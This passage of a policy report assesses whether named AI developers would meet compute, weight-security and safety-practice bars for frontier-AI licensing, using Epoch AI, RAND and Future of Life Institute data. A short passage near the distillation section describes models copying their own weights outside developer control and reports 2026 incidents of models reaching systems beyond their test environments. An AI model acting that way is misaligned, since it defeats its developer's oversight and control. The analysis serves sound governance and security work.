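OpenAI's figure has the best support. The company disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that power using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million chips. Anthropic's figure is based largely on a memo in which OpenAI, its main rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips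 or a late surge in capacity could explain the difference, or the memo could be wrong. Even the low end of Anthropic's range would clear the high bar.

Google DeepMind uses about a third of Google's computing power. Google says that around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's Gemini models. Some of the rest ranks search results and chooses advertisements. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, but its lab used fewer than half of them because Instagram's systems for choosing posts and ads also need many chips. Counting all of a parent company's chips as its lab's would therefore overstate both labs' computing power by a factor of two or three.

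A lab can't use all of its own chips to train a model. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users. If it kept ChatGPT running, it had perhaps 870,000 H100-equivalents left, and a high-bar run would occupy more than a third of those for 90 days. Training also needs fast links between chips, because they constantly exchange results during a run. A small group of chips can answer a user's question by itself, so capacity scattered over many cities is much better suited to serving users than to training.

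Contracts also limit access to computing power. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that could amount to 25 percent of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably cannot move those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its total.

The estimates are a year old, but most of these developers now have a stronger case for qualifying. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, and the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times the previous year's amount. Anthropic has also signed large new computing contracts.

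xAI is harder to judge because it has become a landlord. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of the neighboring Colossus 2. It also planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million. If it has built even half of that and kept most of it, xAI passes the high bar easily. Epoch AI wrote in September that SpaceX had scaled its data centers rapidly and was renting capacity to Google too, but gave no figure for what xAI had kept for itself.

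### Shares by country

In the shares below, chips are counted under the country where their owner is headquartered, so an American company's data center in Malaysia counts as American. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many chips are located in each country.

| Home of the owner | Share of world computing power, end of 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 78% | Five hyperscalers 71%, CoreWeave about 4%, xAI about 3% |
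| China | Just over 5%, or about 9% with smuggled chips | Legal purchases and Huawei chips; the smuggled part is very uncertain |
| All other countries and unidentified owners | Roughly 13% | Remainder |

The American share is a minimum, because some of the unidentified owners are smaller American cloud companies. The last row can't be split into shares for France, South Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf states. All five developers in Epoch AI's dataset on users of computing power are American, and together they use about 6 million H100-equivalents, several times what all Chinese companies own.

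### What Chinese developers can get

China's five percent of the world total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia chips that Chinese customers bought officially since 2022 account for about 400,000 of these, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Most of the rest probably comes from Huawei, which has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by rated speed. Epoch AI cautions that Huawei's chips may not match their rated speeds in use. If they reach only 20 percent utilization instead of 40, a developer needs twice as many for the same run.

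Estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 differ, though perhaps not by much. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a press report that officials expected the company to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes two million Huawei AI chips, which it describes as very aggressive, and still finds that they would supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's output. Huawei's manufacturer can't buy the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's. At either level of production, China could supply several low-bar clusters but would not have a stock of AI chips comparable to America's.

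American export licenses seemed to offer another large source of computing power. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for the search company Baidu, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The most prominent was the H200, an Nvidia chip with about the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Tencent's allocation would meet the low bar more than four times over. Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips, nearly thirteen times the number approved.

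Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Some shipped later. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* gives Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China as $2.4 billion in the three months to October. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $40,000 each, this would be 60,000 to 80,000 chips across all Chinese buyers. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, including those with licenses.

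Chinese companies could also rent computing power. American rules barred them from buying the best chips, but for several years appeared to let them use the same chips in data centers abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers as a result. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seems to have rented on a very large scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called it a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers.

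The Commerce Department moved to close this route on November 16, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. A developer with that many would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

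The rule still allows rentals with a license. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the department will review applications case by case. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, so rentals from before the rule may still be running in December 2026. A company that passes the low bar today by renting chips could lose access to them and fail it by spring.

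Smuggling is the most uncertain source of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted from legal buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000. The methods are only partly independent, since both rely on investigative reporting and may count some of the same chips.

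One of the largest alleged chip-smuggling cases became a political scandal in November. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspection found only about 86,000 across its sites. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that on November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Alibaba denies that the unit diverted any restricted chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it, and that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba. If so, Alibaba's access to some of the chips in the case may have been legal,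 at least as the industry then read the rules.

No public source breaks down China's computing power by developer, so the verdicts on Chinese developers are inferences. Meeting the low bar would take about 3 percent of the country's legal stock, or 6 percent at the lower utilization assumed for Huawei. Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds, and ByteDance has rented heavily abroad. It would be surprising if any of the three fell short, so all three pass. Meeting the high bar would take more than a quarter of the legal stock at the end of 2025. One of the three might have that much by now, counting new Huawei chips and foreign rentals, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

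DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are smaller companies that must buy chips or rent them from larger ones. Money limits them too. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Any of the three might have contracts for 32,000 H100-equivalents, or the Huawei equivalent, but nobody has shown this publicly. None of them plausibly controls 320,000. The phone maker Xiaomi has more money, but the size of its fleet is just as unclear. It too might have 32,000 H100-equivalents but does not plausibly control 320,000.

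### Mistral and the state-backed projects

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that strengthen the AI industry of a country other than the United States. Epoch AI reports that these projects made up 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, and that the main customers were Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nvidia had sold the equivalent of over 13 million H100 chips by the end of that year, most of them in 2025, so the projects may have received the equivalent of roughly a million. That computing power is divided among many buyers, and cloud companies own many of the projects.

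The best guide to individual countries' computing power is what governments and companies announced in 2025, though what they have since installed may differ. Mistral planned a French data center with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total would equal about 45,000 H100s. That would meet the low bar if the chips are running and Mistral keeps most of them for its own use. Nvidia also promised more than 260,000 chips to South Korea. The largest share, 60,000 chips for Naver, would far exceed the low bar but reach only about half of the high one.

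In the United Arab Emirates, the Stargate UAE project was due to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. That might be enough for about 170,000 H100-equivalents, judging by a similar site in Texas. However, OpenAI is one of the project's partners, and chips used by an American tenant would not be available to the Technology Innovation Institute or Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI. India's government has pooled about 38,000 chips for its startups to share, and Sarvam would need nearly all of them to qualify. Japan's public research supercomputer ABCI 3.0 has about 6,000 H200s, a fifth of the low bar. The sizes of NTT's and Preferred Networks' private fleets are unknown.

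It is impossible to tell whether any of these developers passes the low bar. The high bar is easier to judge because a fleet of 320,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide. At the Texas site's ratio, the computing equipment alone would need about 370 megawatts, and a developer with that much power would normally publicize it. The lack of any such report is fair evidence that most of these developers fail the high bar. The Emirati developers are an exception because their government has the money and the construction projects, and outsiders can't see how it allocates the capacity.

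### Tenants, landlords and efficient developers

Anthropic has access to large amounts of computing power without owning the chips. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for it as part of Project Rainier. At the end of 2025, the campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about two months. Colossus 1 would need slightly more than 90 days for the same run. Anthropic meets both thresholds, but a test based on chip ownership would have wrongly excluded it.

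Renting makes it less certain that a developer will keep meeting the computing requirement. Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic with chips while competing with it, and Anthropic reportedly pays up to $15 billion a year for its Colossus capacity. A licensing authority would want contracts that last at least as long as the planned run and let the tenant use enough chips together. It would also have to consider whether governments could restrict rentals, since the November rule put Chinese companies' foreign rentals in doubt with 90 days' notice but did not affect the chips they own at home.

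Other companies have many chips but no leading model. CoreWeave had about 780,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, but its customers decide what runs on them, so few of those chips would count toward CoreWeave's own application. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, enough for almost 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Tesla therefore passes the low bar, although its main AI product drives cars. Computing power is evidence that a company could try to train a frontier model, but a regulator can infer little from it about whether the attempt would succeed.

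Microsoft and Amazon fall between these two. Based on Epoch AI's comparison with xAI's fleet, each of the four largest hyperscalers owned roughly 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia chips alone. Both companies pass the low bar, which would require less than 2 percent of that. According to Epoch AI, their labs appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's and presumably use far fewer chips. It is unclear how many chips they could take from paying customers for a run that meets the high bar.

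The criterion works worst for a developer that trains strong models with little computing power. A company with 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, would fail even the low bar, even if it had trained a model close to the best. Refusing it a license on this ground would make no sense, because it would have shown that it doesn't need the additional chips. Moonshot or DeepSeek may be in roughly this position.

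The harm this criterion does depends on the coverage threshold. If lawmakers set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as California did for its reporting duties, the company needs no license for its 90-day run, so the criterion does not harm it. The company would be shut out only if it ran the same chips for about ten months, because it would then cross the threshold but still fail the 90-day test. If the threshold were based on capability, every efficient developer would need a license, and the compute criterion would shut some of them out. Lawmakers who choose a capability threshold would do better to drop the criterion or use it only to decide which applicants to inspect first.

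The verdicts apply the bars as they stand, for December 2026.

| Developer | Low bar (10^26 FLOP in 90 days) | High bar (10^27 FLOP in 90 days) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pass | Pass | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents a year ago, nearly all rented |
| Google | Pass | Pass | About 1.6 million in use at its lab a year ago |
| Anthropic | Pass | Pass | About 1.2 million a year ago, nearly all rented |
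| Meta | Pass | Pass | About 1 million in use at its lab a year ago |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Pass | Cannot be told | Rents out much of its fleet; size of the remainder unconfirmed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Pass | Cannot be told | Very large fleets, but the labs' shares are unknown |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Pass | Cannot be told | Inferred from the national stock, their clouds and foreign rentals |
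| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi | Cannot be told | Fail | No public fleet figures; the high bar exceeds a quarter of China's legal stock at the end of 2025 |
| Mistral | Cannot be told | Fail | Announced site would pass the low bar if complete |
| Cohere | Cannot be told | Fail | No public fleet figure and no sign of a very large site |
| Naver, SK Telecom, LG AI Research | Cannot be told | Fail | Large South Korean orders, deliveries unconfirmed |
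| NTT, Preferred Networks | Cannot be told | Fail | Private fleets unknown; no sign of a very large site |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Large Emirati projects, but their allocation is unknown |
| Sarvam AI | Cannot be told | Fail | Would need nearly all of India's shared pool for the low bar |

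## Security of model weights

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but a thief who copies the finished weights needs none of them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things the thief would need. One is the computing power to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The other is the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, which the thief might work out from the weights. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

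Theft of a licensed model's weights gives a copy to someone who never applied for a license. The licensing authority can't inspect that copy, attach conditions to it or suspend it. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing leaks at Meta and Mistral.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing employees and picking up the signals that electronic equipment leaks. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and the experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each class. RAND then assigned each protection to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it is meant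 to stop. Every level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; encryption whenever the weights move |
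| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access; sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; chips that keep the weights encrypted during use, where available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

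SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders. At SL4, the developer also stops relying on its own software at critical points and builds the protection into hardware, for example with a device that limits outgoing data. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, while a page-long answer takes up about four kilobytes. If the device let out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 230 days to extract two terabytes, but only 25 page-long answers could get through each second, far too few for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal business, while others expected severe harm to legitimate use and little benefit.

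Experts' opinions on the upper security levels ranged from believing that security level 3 (SL3) protections would stop any attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A licensing authority therefore couldn't simply adopt SL4 as a checklist. It would have to hire people who know how intelligence agencies work and let them try to steal the weights.

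RAND cautions that its security levels mostly assume a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. A developer has a much harder task if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against it. This caveat matters especially for an international regime, because a developer could meet every technical requirement and still have to hand over the weights when its government asked.

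### Work on the highest levels

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 an option for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

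Under the draft, a developer would do its research and training on a network with no outside connections. The systems that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network and run only approved code. Each enclave would occupy a single facility and have a physical cap on outgoing data, so staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that developers might have to stop training one model across several sites. Current chips also fall short, since memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer. New hardware features take years to develop.

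In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks, which are part of this plan, would be feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. The Task Force's target is only slightly later, so they mostly disagree about whether SL5 would come in time.

Cost is the other obstacle to SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that firms lack the incentive to pay for SL5 because each extra layer costs more while much of the benefit goes to society. A license that required SL5 would change that incentive, since a firm that didn't pay couldn't operate. But according to the agenda, SL5 also requires some powers and facilities that only governments have. An authority that demanded SL5 could therefore end up refusing a developer because its government hadn't helped. That risk is a good reason to set the high bar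 at SL4.

Even perfect protection of the weights would leave a developer's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for securing methods, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A thief who learns a method still has to train a model, so the leak is less immediately dangerous than the theft of finished weights, but the method could be very valuable to a rival with plenty of chips.

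### Anthropic's claims

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), part of the company's own scale, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 covers safeguards against misuse as well as protection of the weights. The company first applied it to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

The security half of ASL-3 is meant to make Anthropic highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic planned for attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and state programs using broad, untargeted techniques. This is close to RAND's SL3. Some of the measures also match, such as the plan to sweep offices for hidden devices described in NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The largest difference was that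 Anthropic promised to address only basic insider risk and excluded sophisticated or state-compromised employees.

Version 3 of the policy goes further on insiders. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it requires protection against insider threats and recommends that all AI companies guard even against their own chief executives. The recommendations for the industry also mention RAND's SL4, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets them out separately from the company's own roadmap, so the mention is not a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4.

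The claims in the mid-2026 version of Anthropic's roadmap are more modest. The company hopes to remain highly protected against most attackers but says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It planned to finish most of its listed security improvements by July 2027. The public version is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible but leaves outsiders with little to check, so a licensing authority would need the full text.

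The best-argued outside challenge is *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum. Its premise is that a company's weights are no more secure than the data centers that hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the post interprets as including teams at the cloud companies that host its weights. The post argues that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand those teams. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied in a note, and the post's author was unsure what to make of the reply.

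The post offers only an inference, with no evidence of a theft. But the problem it identifies is real and has grown as Anthropic has started renting chips from its competitors. The usual technical solution is confidential computing, in which the chips keep the weights encrypted so the data center's owner can't read them. RAND lists this as an SL4 measure and in 2024 considered it not ready for production. A company renting chips may therefore need an SL4 measure to protect its weights from an attacker that RAND places at SL3.

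### The delay to January

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Dario Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He also called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, he will extend the delay if progress falls short by January. Smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime.

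Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei says is representative of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

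The delay shows that Anthropic takes weight theft seriously, and it is better evidence than a policy document because delaying gives rivals time to catch up. It also suggests that in November the company didn't consider its protections good enough for its next model. An outsider can't tell whether the 18,000 fixes reflect thorough work or a poor starting point without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

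All of these details come from Anthropic, as do its risk reports, although the company's policy provides for external review of the reports. The February 2026 report has a section on weight security and the August report has an appendix on it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written from a cybersecurity perspective. The commentary also notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The gap didn't concern the weights, but it shows that a well-staffed company can be wrong about its own defenses for almost a year. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reports that documents about the company's unreleased Mythos model leaked in March 2026. The leak involved documents, not weights, which should be much better protected.

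Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside an AI company, could eventually provide outside confirmation of its security. Amodei says they have started at Anthropic. But thezvi reports that AI companies aren't giving such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator without access to the most sensitive systems can't confirm that they are secure. Even with full access, an evaluator would need quite different skills from those used to test a model's behavior.

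### Claims by other developers

A company usually states its security goals in its safety framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assessed nine companies on evidence up to June 3, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated such frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. A company without a framework may still describe its security elsewhere, for example in documents for business customers.

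The frameworks that the four American companies published in 2025 expressed their goals in different ways:

- Google DeepMind used RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.
- xAI aimed to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This covers most of the outsiders in RAND's SL3 but doesn't mention employees.
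- OpenAI listed types of controls, such as restricted access and several layers of defense, without tying them to a RAND level.
- Meta promised protection against hacking and theft for its most dangerous models, as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

It is unconfirmed whether the companies' 2026 documents keep these goals. Google's approach is the easiest to compare with the bars, but the security level it requires depends on what a model can do. Google could follow its framework and still keep a strong model at SL2 if it judged that the model didn't speed up AI research enough to require SL3. Meta's qualification is weaker still, because Meta itself would decide what was commercially practicable.

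Independent checks of these frameworks seem rare. The Future of Life Institute advised Google DeepMind to set up an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing mechanisms. These recommendations concern the safety frameworks as a whole, so either company may already have a separate security audit.

### Whether a developer that publishes weights can hold a license

A developer that publishes a model's weights would fail even the low bar to be licensed for that model, however well it guards its servers. A license presupposes that the authority can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, and nobody can withdraw published weights.

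The second premise is very hard to dispute. People who have downloaded a model keep their copies even if websites delete theirs. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis because securing particular copies no longer has any value.

The first premise is weaker. An authority can revoke a reactor license, but states also approve acts that nobody can undo, such as releasing a new insect to control a pest. In those cases, the authority has to be confident beforehand. The premise therefore holds for a license with continuing conditions but not for a one-time approval. The conclusion also covers only the published model, so it doesn't show that the developer is unfit to train another.

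One reply builds on this distinction by licensing training separately from release. A developer that intends to publish its weights would have to protect them to SL3 during training and testing, so that theft could not preempt the decision, and would then ask permission to publish. If the tests found a serious danger, the authority could refuse and the developer could keep the model closed, but this works only where the authority is actually able to refuse.

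A second reply is to allow publication of models below a capability limit. RAND similarly writes that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Hassabis's plan would also allow open models that passed the same tests as closed ones. But users can retrain a published model, remove its safeguards and improve it with methods that didn't exist when the authority tested it. The authority would therefore have to test deliberately altered versions and leave a margin for later improvements. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss model, by training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. A capability limit seems workable for models well behind the frontier, but it gives little help to a developer that wants to publish the best model in the world.

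Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, rejects the idea behind the criterion. According to TechCentral, he believes that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, and he released his latest model openly. His view has some merit in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Open weights also protect users from a sudden shutdown like that of Fable 5. Some American companies also support open models. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter in summer 2026 urging the American government to protect open-source AI. OpenAI joined after a short delay, and Anthropic didn't sign.

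Broad access helps much less if the defense is slow or doesn't exist. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but nobody can distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen that quickly. Tang's view therefore supports deciding whether to publish a model based on the type of danger it poses, rather than publishing every model.

Many developers publish some models and withhold their best. Alibaba does this with Qwen, and Google and OpenAI have published smaller models while keeping their flagships closed. The low bar applies only to the models that a developer wants to license, so a closed flagship can qualify whatever else the firm has published. If the bar applied to whole firms, all three of these developers would fail because of models that may pose little risk. An authority would still have to check whether a firm trained its open models on the flagship's answers, because those models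 might then have some of the capabilities that the license was meant to contain.

### Distillation and models that act outside their test environment

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A rival can do this without permission by sending a model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival never obtains the weights, and it needs its own chips and usually its own partly trained model. The resulting imitation may be weaker than the original in some areas, whereas someone who steals the weights has the original model.

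Weight theft and distillation overlap somewhat in security planning. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attacks, along with model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from a model's answers. At SL3, it recommends limiting how many queries one set of login details can make. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect a model's outputs because rivals could use them for distillation. But a developer that sells access must send answers to customers, and securing its servers doesn't stop a rival from getting those answers through false accounts. Identity checks and monitoring are better defenses. A developer whose model a rival has distilled shouldn't fail the security criterion for that reason alone.

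A model would breach weight security if it copied its own weights to a computer that its developer didn't control. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defenses against states to help substantially, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for this threat. The 2026 incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments were a matter of safety practice, because the concern was what the models did with their tools.

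### Verdicts on security

Anthropic passes the low bar because its weights are closed and its published security program covers roughly the attackers in SL3. It fails the high bar because it does not publicly claim to meet SL4. It might pass if an outsider tested its new restricted clusters and confirmed that they meet SL4.

The verdicts assume that developers that usually publish their weights would seek a license for a model whose weights they publish. A developer marked "unconfirmed" has no verdict because its security program in December 2026 has not been confirmed, and it may well have published one that passes.

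| Developer | Low bar (closed weights and a published program aimed at SL3) | High bar (SL4 or above, confirmed by an outsider) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pass | Fail | Program covers roughly SL3 attackers; no claim to have reached SL4 |
| Google | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 2025 framework used RAND's levels; the level for Gemini 4 Carbon is unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 2025 framework listed controls but no RAND level |
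| xAI (SpaceX) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 2025 goal covered non-state attackers but didn't mention employees |
| Meta | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 2025 framework promised protection without a RAND level |
| Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance, NTT | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Models mostly closed; security targets unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi | Fail | Fail | Usually publish their weights |
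| Moonshot | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Fails both bars if the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are public |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Mistral, Naver, Preferred Networks | Fail for published models; unconfirmed for closed ones | Fail for published models; unconfirmed for closed ones | Publish some models and withhold others |
| Cohere, LG AI Research | Fail for published models; unconfirmed for closed ones | Fail for published models; unconfirmed for closed ones | Limits on use don't make published weights recallable |
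| SK Telecom, Technology Innovation Institute, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Sarvam AI | Fail | Fail | Usually publish their weights |

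## Safety practice

A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell access to a model that helps customers build weapons. The safety criterion asks whether a developer looks for dangers of this kind and holds a model back when it finds them. Outsiders can't watch that work, but they can look for six things:

- a published safety framework
- dangerous-capability results for a particular model, usually in a document called a system card
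- tests by outside experts before release
- an audit, in which an independent party checks the developer's own tests or its compliance with the framework
- reports of serious incidents
- a named person or body with the power to halt training or release

Frameworks and halting powers are rules, and a developer can have good rules without following them. Test results, audits and incident reports are evidence of what developers do, but they also need careful reading. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A rule requiring outside tests "before release" would have allowed that internal use before testing finished. A promise to stop at a stated limit is even harder to check, because outsiders can see whether a developer keeps it only when a model reaches the limit.

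### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public documents and news reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the domains they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains.

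Two domains are directly relevant to the safety bars. "Safety frameworks" covers a company's written rules, and "risk assessment" covers the tests it ran on its flagship model.

| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
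| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The index also prints OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one place, but on its scale a C+ starts at 2.3.

If a licensing authority required a B (3.0), no company would pass. Three would pass at C (2.0), four at D+ (1.3) and six at D- (0.7). Google clears the C threshold by only 0.01, and Meta clears D+ by only 0.02. Each company received up to 42 grades, and Google would have fallen below a C if three of its grades had been one step lower. A threshold of C- (1.7) would admit the same three companies with much more room for error.

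The overall score also includes matters that a frontier AI license might not cover, such as military contracts and whistleblower policies, and this changes which developers pass. With a pass mark of D-, the authority would license Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published no safety framework, and refuse xAI, which has published one. xAI scores higher than both in the two domains that matter most for a license. It ranks lower overall mainly because it got an F for current harms, after reports that its Grok model had produced sexualized images of real people, including minors. An authority might well refuse xAI for that reason, but it should state the reason explicitly rather than rely on the overall score.

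On December 2, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition as the latest. The previous two editions came out in July and December 2025, so another may come out soon. The current scores are for models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their developers have since replaced.

### Objections to the index and two other ratings

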